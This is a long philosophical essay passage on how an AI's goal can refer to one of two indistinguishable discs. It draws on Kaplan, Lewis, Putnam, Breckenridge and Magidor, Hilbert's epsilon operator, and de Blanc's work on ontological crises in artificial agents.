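**Case 2.** On the duplicate Earth, one formula yields two goals. AI 1 guards A and AI 2 guards B, as their engineers want. Kaplan has a similar example with identical twins, whom he calls Castor and Pollux, the same names as the spheres in Black's dialogue. They grow up under identical conditions, and scientists correct any differences that develop between their brains. Each says, "My brother was born before I was," and one is right and the other wrong. Kaplan adds that it would not help if Castor had a private concept of himself that he associated with the word "I", because Pollux would have the same concept.

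The two machines' objectives can conflict. If both vaults are about to collapse and a passing ship has room for only one disc, AI 1 prefers that the ship take disc A, and AI 2 prefers that it take disc B. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) compares such agents to two nationalists in different countries who both believe "my country right or wrong".

Philosophers differ over whether the machines have the same goal. For Kaplan and Perry, the machines are in the same state but their goals have different contents. Lewis would say that both machines want the same thing, to be a machine whose disc survives, and that AI 1 gets it if A survives and AI 2 if B does. Lewis accepts that Perry's scheme works as well as his own and objects only that it is more complicated, so not much seems to depend on the choice. The engineer needs to know the state the machines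 share to predict what either will do, and also needs to know where a machine is to find out whether it has succeeded.

A first-person goal is hard to share. If the engineer on our Earth sends the formula to AI 2, hoping for help with A, AI 2 will go on guarding B. Kaplan, following Frege, notes that to repeat tomorrow what they said today using "today", a speaker has to say "yesterday". The engineer would similarly have to change the words, perhaps to "the disc in the vault that this message came from".

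An AI that doesn't know which copy it is can also fail to act on a goal it has. Suppose a fire threatens both vaults, and each AI has a complete map that numbers the vaults 1 and 2 but doesn't mark which one the AI is in. (Lewis uses a map like this to show that knowledge can be incomplete without being wrong.) Each AI can close its own door by hand or send a command that closes door 1 or door 2. Closing its own door is certain to score 1. If it sends the command for door 1, its duplicate will do the same, and only the disc in vault 1 will survive. An AI that thinks it equally likely to be in either vault then expects a score of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

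All this assumes that "I" refers to one running machine, which is less clear for software than for people. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) points out that many copies of a language model can run at once. It describes a test in which a model learns of another deployment with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and has to answer whether that deployment is itself. If AI 1 counted AI 2 as itself, "the disc in my vault" would fit two discs, and the engineer would face the same problem as with Kaplan's vines.

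**Case 3.** In the symmetrical universe, an AI in A's half can have a goal about A for the same reason as on the duplicate Earth. An AI on the axis can't, because the half-turn leaves it where it is. A name-free U(*w*, *c*) must therefore give the same score whether only A or only B survives, which limits this AI to the original eight columns. It can't use "the disc on my left" either, because its two cameras face opposite ways and the left of one is the right of the other.

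### Copying a first-person want into an AI

People often express what they want with words like "I", "my" and "us", and an AI that learns its values from people has to interpret these words. *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto*, a forum post in which a writer discusses their own short story, warns of what may happen when values containing such words are copied. (*De re* attitudes are about a particular thing, however one describes it.) If a person wants a cookie, the want has the form "*c* gets a cookie", where *c* is the person. An AI that copied this but replaced *c* with itself would want the cookie for itself. The mistake would be far more serious with a preference for one's own kind. The author thinks that an AI that really learned human values would treat humans the way humans treat cattle.

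A commenter replied that this is not a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a person wants from their actions, assuming they act more or less rationally. An AI that watches someone it has labelled human24 try to get a cookie will learn the want "human24 gets a cookie", not "I get a cookie", unless its designers deliberately make it learn the second. In the notation used above, it learns U(*w*, human24), which depends only on *w*. The commenter conceded that vaguer plans to have an AI "learn human values and then want that" could have a problem.

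The author answered that real wants are more complicated than this one, because an AI has to know why human24 wants the cookie, how hungry they are and how healthy the cookie is before it can help sensibly. That may be true, but it gives no reason to expect the AI to want the cookie for itself. The author's stronger answer is that people often want an AI to act as a person would, not to want a person to do something. A system that learns by imitating people may have no step that replaces "I" with a label for the speaker.

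The same difference applies to the discs. Suppose the engineer wants to protect "the disc in my vault", and the AI learns this goal while it is also in the vault. If it copies the goal in the first person, and someone then installs it in the harbour warehouse of case 1, it may start guarding B. If it learns the goal in the third person, it will keep trying to protect the disc in human24's vault. But "human24" is itself a label, and on the duplicate Earth, like "Alpha", it refers to whatever each AI's own camera has been recording.

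## Natural properties and arbitrary choice, 1977 to 2012

*Realism and Reason* (1977) describes speakers as building a symbolic representation of their environment. Hilary Putnam argued there, and further in *Models and Reality* (1980), that any such representation fits the environment in a great many ways, so no number of true sentences can determine what their words refer to. If he is right, an AI without a camera could not settle which things labels such as "human24" and "Alpha" stand for by adding true sentences to its records.

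### Reassigning every word at once

Suppose a very small language for describing case 1 has names for disc A, disc B and an engineer called Emma. Emma is standing in the vault with A in her hand, and B is in the warehouse. Now let all the words change their reference at once, so that whatever was about A is now about B, whatever was about B is now about Emma, and whatever was about Emma is now about A.

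| Expression | Ordinary reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Alpha" | A | B |
| "Beta" | B | Emma |
| "Emma" | Emma | A |
| "is a disc" | applies to A and B | applies to B and Emma |
| "is in the vault" | applies to A and Emma | applies to A and B |
| "is holding" | relates Emma to A | relates A to B |

"Emma is holding Alpha" is true on both the ordinary and the shifted reading. It is true on the shifted reading because "Emma" stands for A, "Alpha" stands for B, and "is holding" relates A to B. "Beta is in the vault" is false on both readings. On the shifted reading, "Beta" stands for Emma, and "is in the vault" no longer applies to her. "Some disc is not in the vault" is true on both readings, but on the shifted reading the "disc" that makes it true is Emma.

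To see why this always works, let P(*x*) be the object that takes over from *x*. If a name *a* used to stand for *o*, it now stands for P(*o*), and a general term F now applies to P(*x*) exactly when it used to apply to *x*. So "*a* is F" is true on the shifted reading exactly when F used to apply to *o*, which is when the sentence was true before. Longer sentences follow by the same steps as in the proof about automorphisms. Putnam's argument doesn't need the symmetrical world that proof required, because it changes the meanings of the words instead of keeping them fixed.

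The idea is older than Putnam. Lewis found it in a 1928 article by the mathematician M. H. A. Newman. Sud, in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, traces it through W. V. Quine's work in the 1960s to John Wallace, who set out explicit permutation arguments in the mid-1970s. Putnam added an alarming conclusion about truth. If the only constraint on our words is that our theory should come out true, then almost any consistent theory will come out true, whatever the world is like. Lewis notes that the world only has to contain enough things.

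The shift in the table need not change a goal's scores. Suppose the shift is the same in every possible outcome, so that "survives" applies to P(*x*) exactly when *x* survives. "Alpha" now stands for B, but "survives" stands for a strange property that B has exactly when A is intact. The goal "Alpha survives" therefore still scores 1, 1, 0, 0, as the engineer wanted. An AI that maximises the score will protect A, so the engineer need not care what each separate word refers to.

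The engineer should worry more about a reading on which "Alpha" refers to B and "survives" keeps its ordinary meaning. In case 1, this reading would make some true records false, because "Alpha is in the vault" would then place B in the vault. But in the symmetrical universe, let P be the half-turn that swaps A with B and everything else with its duplicate. Every general term still applies to the same things as before. Only the names change what they refer to, so all the records are still true, but the goal now scores 1, 0, 1, 0. With duplicates, then, a puzzle about words affects which disc the AI has reason to save.

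### "Just more theory"

Emma was holding A when she introduced the name, but an engineer can't rule out the shifted reading by adding "Alpha is the disc that Emma is holding" to the AI's records. That sentence is also true on the shifted reading, where "Emma" stands for A and the only "disc" that A is "holding" is B. Adding "a name refers to whatever caused people to start using it" doesn't help either, because someone can reinterpret "refers" and "caused" along with the rest. Putnam called such additions "just more theory".

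Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that this confused two demands. Let C be whatever constrains reference, such as a causal connection. One demand is that our words be interpreted so that our *description* of C comes out true, and Putnam is right that this is easy to meet. The other is that the interpretation actually conform to C. On the shifted reading, "Alpha" stands for B, which Emma has never touched, so the reading violates C even though it makes our description of C true.

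A sceptic can still ask what the words "actually conform to C" refer to, and can ask again after every answer. Lewis concedes that the defender can't win a debate under those rules, but adds that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another." He also thinks Putnam is inconsistent in exempting people who believe in a supernatural grasp of objects from the objection. If a theory of causal contact is just more theory, so is a theory of mystical contact, and it is hard to see why catching a cat in one's "noetic rays" should fix reference better than holding the cat.

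Lewis concluded that speakers' decisions do not determine how reference works. Any such decision would be something they say or think, and so could be reinterpreted like any other sentence.

### What naturalness can rule out

Lewis was a causal descriptivist, so the missing outside constraint had to be something other than causation. He took up a suggestion that G. H. Merrill, who was not a realist, had made to realists. The suggestion was that some things and classes have boundaries that follow real similarities and differences in nature, which makes them better candidates for reference than a random assortment. Merrill treated this as all or nothing, whereas Lewis made it a matter of degree. Lewis's example of a poor candidate is the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, though he could still refer to it by listing its parts.

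At the top of Lewis's scale are the properties that physics treats as fundamental, such as mass and charge. Others rank lower the longer the chain of definitions that connects them to the fundamental ones. Cats and puddles need long chains, and random assortments far longer ones. As Williams's chapter *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains, this preference comes on top of an interpretation's fit with what speakers say. One could write

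score(I) = fit(I) + *k* × naturalness(I)

where I is an interpretation of the whole language and *k* says how much naturalness counts. The formula is more exact than anything in Lewis, who said that the terms of trade between the two are vague. Philosophers now call this kind of theory reference magnetism, as if natural things attracted words. Sud reports an argument by Wolfgang Schwarz that Lewis did not hold the theory himself and offered it only to people who shared certain of Putnam's assumptions.

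A preference for natural referents does help the engineer. It favours A over an object that consists of A until the end of 2029 and of B from then on, because the definition of that object has to mention two discs and a date. Everything observed about "Alpha" so far fits the composite object as well as it fits A, and no test before 2030 could distinguish the two readings. If "Alpha" referred to the composite, the AI would abandon A on 1 January 2030 and start guarding B. Naturalness also rules out the shifted readings in the table, on which "is a disc" applies to B and Emma but not to A.

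Closer rivals are harder to exclude. Quine had asked how anyone could tell that a word refers to rabbits rather than to undetached parts of rabbits, and Lewis admitted that the parts seem only a little less natural, if at all. Similarly, disc A without one atom on its rim is a close rival to disc A, though few engineers would mind if the AI guarded it instead of the whole disc.

B is a different matter. By Lewis's own definition, duplicates have exactly the same perfectly natural properties, and their parts match. So any chain of definitions that marks out A's boundary also marks out B's, with the same number of links. In the symmetrical universe, the reading with the names exchanged has the same fit and the same naturalness as the ordinary one, and the two scores are equal for every value of *k*. The composites tie as well, since "A until 2030, then B" is exactly as natural as "B until 2030,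 then A". (Some later proposals for AI break such ties by giving more weight to locations that are simpler to specify.)

Lewis had already held that if a detective introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain crimes, and two people fit that description perfectly, the name refers equally to both. He regarded a moderate amount of such indeterminacy as undeniable and not especially troubling. It is more troubling in an AI's goal, because the AI may have to choose between the candidates.

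### If causation is the most natural relation

A defender of naturalness can answer that the theory should rank relations as well as objects. Causation may be the most natural relation between a word and a thing, or close to it. The theory would then select causation as the relation between names and their bearers, and "Alpha" would refer to A because of its causal link to A.

It isn't obvious that causation ranks so high, since Lewis's examples of fundamental properties do not include it. If it does, naturalness will keep the word "caused" from standing for a contrived relation, which is a real gain over Putnam. But causation is the same natural relation whether it joins AI 1 to A, AI 2 to B, or an AI on the axis to both discs.

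So even on this answer, naturalness does not tie the goal to A. It helps to decide which kind of link counts, and a particular link that only one disc has then picks out that disc. Chalmers makes a related observation about causal theories in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*. If speakers already judge that causation matters to what "Gödel" refers to, then an outside constraint need only fix the reference of the word "causation", and the speakers' own theory can determine what "Gödel" refers to. That may work for Gödel, but with two discs the speakers' theory would also need a word like "my" or "this".

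Chalmers's main objection to reference magnetism is that there is little evidence for it. The examples that support it all come from the judgements of ordinary speakers. People who learn the chemical facts say that "gold" applies to the element and not to a mixed class of gold and fool's gold. They also expect "mass" to refer to something fundamental, but expect this less of "weight" and hardly at all of "Canberra". Naturalness therefore seems to be already part of what speakers associate with some of their words, and Lewis had given much the same reasons for treating causation as part of what they associate with words.

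If naturalness could also overrule what informed speakers would say, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about Europe's borders. Chalmers, who tentatively credits this example to John Hawthorne, finds that hard to accept. If naturalness never overrules speakers, it can still settle ties that their theory leaves open. But then it might only have to fix the reference of a single word, "natural", and Chalmers calls this picture pleasing but odd. He adds that something must also connect each word with its description, perhaps the word's role in a speaker's reasoning.

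None of this gives the engineer a way to prefer A to B. Chalmers is most willing to use naturalness for breaking ties, but A and B are equally natural. The word "Alpha" also plays the same role in AI 1's reasoning as in AI 2's.

### Williams and the reasons for wanting one disc

J. Robert G. Williams (not the Williams who criticised Strawson) has spent much of his career on the same threat. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, discusses the view that words have whatever meanings the best overall theory of a language assigns them. On this view, permutation arguments seem to show that there is no fact about whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney. Williams (2007) considers Lewis's appeal to naturalness the best reply open to the view's supporters, but according to Sud, he does not accept reference magnetism himself.

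His alternative starts with what it would be reasonable for a person to think and do. Radical interpretation assigns beliefs and desires to a person so as to make the best sense of their behaviour. In Williams's "substantive" version, the best interpretation is roughly the one on which the person responds well to the reasons they have. In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams (2018) uses this version to explain why the concept of moral wrongness seems to keep its reference even between communities that apply it to different acts. The explanation relies on assumptions about what people really ought to do, so wrongness need not be a natural property in Lewis's sense.

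The approach applies to the discs more easily than naturalness does, although Williams does not discuss such a case. It counts against the composite, because nobody has a sensible reason to want A preserved until 2030 and B after that. Emma may also have reasons to care about A that do not extend to B, such as having recorded it or promised a colleague to look after it. An interpreter trying to make her behaviour reasonable will take "Alpha" to stand for A. But these reasons depend on Emma's dealings with A. Her duplicate made a matching promise about B, and an AI on the axis has no better reason to care about one disc than about the other.

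### The two square roots of −1

The discs always leave some hope of a causal chain or a pointing finger. Mathematics provides a case with neither. Exactly two complex numbers give −1 when squared, and mathematicians call them *i* and −*i*. A complex number has the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are real numbers, and its conjugate is *a* − *bi*. Conjugation exchanges *i* and −*i*, and it preserves addition and multiplication. For multiplication,

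(*a* + *bi*)(*c* + *di*) = (*ac* − *bd*) + (*ad* + *bc*)*i*

(*a* − *bi*)(*c* − *di*) = (*ac* − *bd*) − (*ad* + *bc*)*i*

so the product of the conjugates is the conjugate of the product. Conjugation is therefore an automorphism, and every algebraic formula that is true of *i* is true of −*i*. The cube of *i* is −*i*, for example, which might seem to be a peculiarity of *i*, but the cube of −*i* is *i*, so each of the two has its own negative as its cube. Names for real numbers don't help, because conjugation leaves real numbers where they are, as the half-turn leaves the axis.

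Students learn to draw *i* above the line of real numbers, but this distinguishes *i* from −*i* only once someone has chosen which side of the page is up. Mathematicians can also define complex numbers as ordered pairs of real numbers, with *i* as (0, 1) and −*i* as (0, −1). The pairs differ, but calling (0, −1) "*i*" instead would give all the same theorems.

Gottlob Frege wrote in 1884 that geometrical points, taken singly, are impossible to tell apart, whereas "each number has its own peculiarities." The philosopher Robert Brandom has pointed out that *i* and −*i* are exceptions. This is awkward for Frege, who wanted to found arithmetic on logic and definitions, because a purely algebraic definition of *i* also fits −*i*. In a 2018 blog post, *What i and -i could not be*, Schwarz raises the same problem for philosophers who take numbers to be positions in an abstract structure. If *i*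 were the property given by its complete structural description, it would be the same property as −*i*, and −1 would have one square root instead of two. Schwarz doubts that believing in an independent realm of numbers helps, since it is hard to see how the word "*i*" could refer to one number in that realm rather than the other.

Shapiro (2008), in *Identity, indiscernibility, and ante rem structuralism*, accepts that the two square roots of −1 are indiscernible and denies that mathematics needs anything to tell them apart. He suggests that "*i*" works like a parameter in a proof, a temporary name like "*x*" in "let *x* be one of the solutions". Unusually for a parameter, "*i*" has stayed in use since mathematicians introduced it centuries ago. Shapiro later compared "the square root of −1" with "the extra pawn" in a chess set that came with nine white pawns. People can say that they never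 needed the extra pawn even though no particular pawn is the extra one.

If "Alpha" is a parameter for one of the discs, the goal "Alpha survives" scores 1 when both survive and 0 when neither does. In the two middle rows, where only one survives, the goal is true if the parameter takes the surviving disc as its value and false if it takes the other. Mathematicians don't face such cases, because they prove only what is true of both roots. But an AI with one seat left in the rescue vehicle can save only one disc, so it must choose between the two middle rows.

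### Reference without anything that determines it

Breckenridge and Magidor (2012) argue in *Arbitrary Reference* that a temporary name refers to a particular object, although we cannot know which one. On their view, when someone says "Let *n* be an arbitrary number", "*n*" refers to one ordinary number, perhaps 58 or 2,345,043. Likewise, when someone says "Let Pierre be an arbitrary Frenchman", "Pierre" refers to an actual Frenchman.

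Breckenridge and Magidor hold that nothing determines which Frenchman "Pierre" refers to, apart from the fact that it refers to him. They accept that "Pierre" could therefore refer to Jacques Chirac in one world and to Nicolas Sarkozy in another, even if the two worlds differed only in meaning and everyone said, did and thought the same things in producing the name. Most philosophers of language would reject this, because they hold that how people use words settles what the words refer to.

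Another objection is that a speaker must have some special contact with whatever they refer to. Breckenridge and Magidor doubt this, but also give an example that meets the requirement. Alice can see two bottles on a table and says to herself, "Let Jake be an arbitrary bottle on the table." She has the same contact with both bottles, so the requirement doesn't rule out "Jake" referring to one of them.

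They explain why nobody can discover the referent by comparing the case to a coin that has yet to land, assuming that the outcome is genuinely random. Nobody can know now how the coin will land, because nothing about the present determines the result. They admit that the cases differ in one way, since anybody can look at the coin once it has landed, but there is still nothing anybody can look at to find out which bottle Alice has named.

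Breckenridge and Magidor argue that these claims give the best account of a common kind of reasoning. Suppose we know that there are some Frenchmen and that everyone is tall. We say, "Let Jack be one of the Frenchmen. Jack is tall. So Jack is a tall Frenchman, and there is a tall Frenchman." If each line about Jack really meant "there is someone who…", we would be inferring "there is a tall Frenchman" from "there is a Frenchman" and "there is someone tall", which doesn't follow. If "Jack" were meaningless, it would be a mystery why people who have never studied proof theory find the argument persuasive. Kit Fine proposed that such names refer to arbitrary objects, but Breckenridge and Magidor object that there would then be eleven numbers from one to ten, the eleventh being the arbitrary one. If "Jack" refers to some ordinary Frenchman, every step of the argument is as simple as it looks.

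Not knowing which object one is referring to can even be useful. A mathematician who proves something about a triangle drawn on the board may unconsciously rely on its being nearly equilateral. Someone who doesn't know which triangle they are talking about can't make that mistake.

They then apply the idea to indiscernible objects. In a world of two identical spheres, they say, someone can say "Call one of them 'A'", and the name will arbitrarily refer to one. They recognise that a reader may prefer to say that nothing has been named. They argue that this is harder to say about *i*, because mathematicians make so many true statements with the name. Shapiro's account shows that it is still possible, since a parameter can occur in good proofs without standing for a particular square root of −1.

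The proof about automorphisms covers only a stated list of properties and relations, and "refers to" was not on the list, so the proof does not refute arbitrary reference. Suppose an engineer stands on the axis of the symmetrical universe and says, "Let Alpha be one of the discs." If Breckenridge and Magidor are right and the name happens to refer to A, then A has a property that B lacks, that of having been named by someone on the axis. If "refers to" is added to the list, the half-turn is no longer an automorphism. But no camera or instrument could detect the difference, because on their view, which disc the name refers to affects nothing else.

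On Elgin's idea of primitive reference, the engineer could do nothing to make "Alpha" stand for A. With arbitrary reference, the engineer can make "Alpha" stand for one of the discs by stipulation, but nobody can influence which one. Repeating the stipulation is also risky. On Breckenridge and Magidor's account, separate stipulations must be able to yield different results, because someone who lets *m* be a number and then lets *k* be a number has not made *m* equal to *k*. An engineer who reinstalls the AI and types the same line again may therefore have given it a goal about the other disc. It would be safer for the new installation to use the old name with its existing reference, as speakers do in Kripke's account.

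### Haze's object that nobody refers to

Haze (2016), in *A Counterexample to the Breckenridge-Magidor Account of Instantial Reasoning*, describes an argument in which a temporary name can't refer in the way they say. Some objects are never referred to by anyone, perhaps a particular pebble on a distant planet. Haze reasons as follows:

1. There is an object that nobody ever refers to and that is smaller than London.
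2. Let O be such an object.
3. Then O is smaller than London.
4. So there is an object smaller than London.

The argument is clearly valid. But if "O" refers to one of the objects that line 1 is about, it refers to an object that nobody ever refers to, which is a contradiction.

Breckenridge and Magidor allow that some stipulations fail, for instance when nothing fits the description, and they might say that line 2 fails too. Haze answers that nothing about the argument suggests this, and that only someone already committed to their theory would think so.

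This seems right, but it weakens their argument for arbitrary reference more than it counts against arbitrary reference itself. If temporary names can function in Haze's argument without referring to anything, then whatever explains that argument may also explain the one about Jack, and the fact that we can reason well with such names no longer gives us much reason to believe in arbitrary reference. Arbitrary reference may still happen. Both discs in the symmetrical universe could be available for naming, and Haze's contradiction does not arise for them.

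### Hilbert's epsilon operator

Logicians have had a notation for such choices since the 1920s. David Hilbert's epsilon operator turns a general term into a name. The expression ε*x* F(*x*) stands for some object that is F, if there is one, and for an arbitrary object otherwise. A single principle governs it: if anything at all is F, then ε*x* F(*x*) is F. In symbols,

F(*t*) → F(ε*x* F(*x*))

for any term *t*. "There is an F" then says the same as "ε*x* F(*x*) is F", so the operator can replace "there is". Breckenridge and Magidor note that their account is close to systems of this kind, although as far as they know Hilbert was not much concerned with what in the world the operator's choices would correspond to.

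To give the symbol a definite meaning, logicians usually add a choice function *f*, and ε*x* F(*x*) then stands for whatever *f* selects from the set of Fs. The Axiom of Choice guarantees that such a function exists but does not specify one. The rules of the calculus likewise do not determine which of the two discs the expression stands for, because they are valid whichever one *f* selects.

An engineer who uses the operator in a goal also has to be careful about which set it chooses from.

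| Outcome | "The chosen surviving disc survives" | "The disc chosen at the start survives", if *f* selects A | The same goal, if *f* selects B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both survive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A survives | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B survives | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither survives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first goal, the operator chooses from the discs that are left at the end. When only B is left, it has to choose B. By Hilbert's principle, this goal is equivalent to "some disc survives", so it doesn't favour either disc. In the second goal, the operator chooses from the discs that existed at the start, which are the same two in every outcome. This goal gives the engineer the right scores if *f* selects A and the wrong ones if *f* selects B, but the formula doesn't specify *f*.

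A program that reaches the instruction "choose a disc" will typically take the first entry in a list, and the order of the list depends on something, such as which disc the camera recorded first. An auditor could therefore trace the cause of the program's choice. The choice may be arbitrary in the everyday sense that nobody cared how it came out, but it isn't arbitrary in Breckenridge and Magidor's sense.

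### A goal that the AI cannot investigate

Suppose they are right, the engineer on the axis has made the stipulation, and "Alpha" refers to A. The AI's goal really is about A. To act on it, the AI has to estimate which disc that is, and with nothing to favour either it can only assign each a probability of one half. If a plan gives A a chance *p* of surviving and B a chance *q*, the expected score is

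½*p* + ½*q*

An AI with the earlier graded goal, which rewards each surviving disc equally and contains no name, would rank every plan in exactly the same way.

When someone shuffled the discs overnight, a security camera or a guard might have revealed which disc went where, so a cautious AI had reason to put some effort into finding out. With an arbitrary name, no recording and no examination of the discs or the engineer's brain could change the probability that the name refers to a particular disc from one half. The only exception Breckenridge and Magidor allow is testimony from an omniscient being. An AI that kept looking for evidence would waste its time, and one that decided "Alpha" refers to nothing might not protect either disc.

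An engineer who would be content with either disc can do better by choosing one with a coin toss and tying a tag to it. A toss made on the axis has to be truly random, like the decay of a radioactive atom. The AI can then find its disc by looking for the tag or, if the tag falls off, by asking whoever saw the toss.

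## The first formal treatments for artificial agents, 2010 to 2016

A tag tied to a disc is useful only as long as the AI's model of the world contains discs and tags. An AI that learns may replace its model with a better one, and a goal written in terms of the old model may then have nothing to apply to. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. In one example, an agent with a classical model of physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on how atoms move. It then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

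The same could happen to an AI that guards disc A and then learns to describe the vault as a pattern in some field. Its goal has to refer to disc A in the new model too, and not to disc B.

### Two maps between two models

De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of states, which the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step the agent sends out a motor symbol, such as "move left", the model passes to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol that depends on that state. For each motor symbol *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ gives the probabilities of passing from each state to each other state. A matrix *S* gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. Below, a subscript 0 marks the old model and a subscript 1 marks the new one.

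The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, so it can send one new state to several old states with different probabilities. If the old goal was a function *U* of the old states, the new goal is *U* ∘ φ, which gives each new state the average score of the old states it maps to. A second map, θ, leads from old states to new ones. (De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, while noting that it may not be a true inverse.)

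Good maps should allow each model to simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, one can translate the new state into old terms with φ, apply the old model's rule, and translate the result back with θ. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction, and the same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also predict the same sensor symbols. The method chooses φ and θ together to minimise the total error:

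Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ θ*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*S*₁ ‖ *S*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣθ) + *D*(*S*₀ ‖ *S*₁θ)

(The printed formula has an extra factor in each sensor term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. This version follows the paper's wording.)

*D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over all the states. If the true distribution gives a single outcome probability 1, the divergence is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the approximation gives that outcome. It is 0 if *p* = 1, about 0.69 if *p* = ½, and infinite if *p* = 0.

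De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. A computer search that started from random maps and improved them step by step found several local optima, and de Blanc reports the best result from ten runs:

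| New cell | Old cell it maps to |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The new goal therefore scores 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect. De Blanc thought the agent could conceivably have stopped one step short of the end instead, because the corridor was longer than it had believed.

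The fit is imperfect because one model has five cells and the other has four. In the new model, a step left from cell 3 always leads to cell 2. The translated prediction gives this a probability of about 0.355, which adds about 1.04 to the error. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models, but it keeps a goal on the same end of the corridor without a name for that end.

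### A corridor without left and right

De Blanc's map depends only on the structure of the two models, but a corridor looks the same from either end, so structure alone should not be able to favour the right end. The map favours it because de Blanc separately assumes that the motor and sensor symbols are "fixed properties of our agent's embodiment". When the agent changes its model, "move right" is still the same symbol and drives the same motor.

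The following calculation is not in de Blanc's paper. Suppose disc A is at the right end of the corridor and disc B is at the left end, so that the goal is to stand beside A. The map π reverses the old corridor, swapping cell 1 with cell 4 and cell 2 with cell 3. Every pair of maps φ and θ has a mirror image, πφ and θπ, which sends the new left end to the old right end. An agent that used the mirror image would stand beside B.

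With de Blanc's symbols, the mirror image fails. In the new model, moving right from cell 1 leads to cell 2. The mirror image translates cell 1 to the old right end, where moving right changes nothing, and then translates the result back to cell 1. This gives cell 2 a probability of zero, so the error is infinite. The sensor symbols would also have ruled out the mirror image, because the agent would expect to see "right end" while standing at the left end.

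Now weaken the symbols. Let the agent's only actions be "stay" and "take a step in a random direction", and let its sensor report only "end" or "middle". Reversing the corridor changes neither the effects of these actions nor the sensor reports, so π*T*₀ˣπ = *T*₀ˣ and *S*₀π = *S*₀. The four parts of the error can then be checked in turn:

1. θπ*T*₀ˣπφ is equal to θ*T*₀ˣφ, so the first part is unchanged.
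2. *S*₀πφ is equal to *S*₀φ, so the second part is unchanged.
3. The third part compares *T*₀ˣ with πφ*T*₁ˣθπ. Reversing both sides of a comparison doesn't affect the divergence, and *T*₀ˣ reversed is still *T*₀ˣ, so this part is unchanged too.
4. The fourth part compares *S*₀ with *S*₁θπ, and the same reasoning applies.

Every map therefore has the same error as its mirror image. A map that is its own mirror image avoids this tie, but it turns "stand beside A" and "stand beside B" into the same goal.

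| Motor symbols | Sensor symbols | What rules out the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| "left", "right" | "left end", "right end", "middle" | Both sets of symbols |
| "left", "right" | "end", "middle" | The motor symbols |
| "stay", "random step" | "left end", "right end", "middle" | The sensor symbols |
| "stay", "random step" | "end", "middle" | Nothing |

In the last row, a search from random starting maps would send the agent to A or B by chance. Either set of directional symbols is enough to prevent this. De Blanc leaves open what to do when someone replaces the agent's sensors or motors. The table suggests that an engineer who has to replace both should do so one at a time, so that the AI can use the old wheels to work out which way the new camera faces.

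The result is a first-person goal, although de Blanc doesn't describe it as one. On the duplicate Earth, AI 1 and AI 2 would calculate the same φ from the same matrices, but "move right" would take AI 1 to A and AI 2 to B.

A later definition, in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), also relies on something both models share. Each model assigns features to the members of the same set, and a "linear ontology translation" has to turn one model's features into the other's for every member.

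### The length of an address

An engineer who can't rely on the AI's wiring might try to write down where disc A is. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, estimated how long a description must be to specify one place in the universe.

Hutter treats a theory as a computer program and measures its complexity by the program's length in bits. Judged by length alone, one of the best theories of everything would be a very short program that writes out the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in one endless row. The row contains every finite string of bits, including a complete record of our universe (if such a record is finite). But nobody can predict anything from the row without knowing where in it we are, and specifying the place takes about as many bits as the record itself.

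Hutter concludes that a complete theory must include the observer's location. Such a theory consists of a program *q* that generates a universe and a program *s* that extracts from it what one observer sees. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has seen so far, the best has the smallest total length.

In an ordinary universe the address is short. Singling out one item in a list of *N* takes about log₂ *N* bits. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so the Sun's place in a list of them takes about 75 bits. The Earth's place among eight planets takes 3 more, and one person's place among seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits, or about 14 bytes. By comparison, Hutter roughly guesses that a program simulating all known physics would take 20,000 bytes. If people had made a hundred billion discs, one disc's place in a list of them would take about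 37 bits, and its full address, including the star and planet, would take 115.

But a number singles out a disc only if there is a list. Hutter suggests sorting the stars by the date they formed, which the theory provides. This may work for the duplicate Earth of case 2, since one of the two suns may be older. The engineer would still have to find out which sun is ours before writing down its number.

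In the symmetrical universe, A and B have the same date of manufacture, as does every other pair that the half-turn exchanges. Sorting by any pure property leaves each pair tied. If *N* objects form *N*/2 tied pairs, specifying the pair that contains A and B takes log₂ *N* − 1 bits. One more bit would single out one of the two, but no general fact determines whether 0 means A or B.

Hutter's notation hides this because it codes a universe as a string of bits, so one half of the universe has to come earlier in the string. That order comes from the coding, not the universe, and someone could code the same universe with the other half first. The length of an address became important again when alignment researchers asked how to locate one file in a model of physics.

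### When the agent itself is copied

De Blanc's method assumes one agent with one set of sensors and motors. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an environment much larger than the agent may contain other copies of it, in which case the agent no longer has well-defined input and output channels. They ask whether a robot should act as if it were steering both itself and a second robot with the same program and experiences. They still list ontological crises among the open problems.

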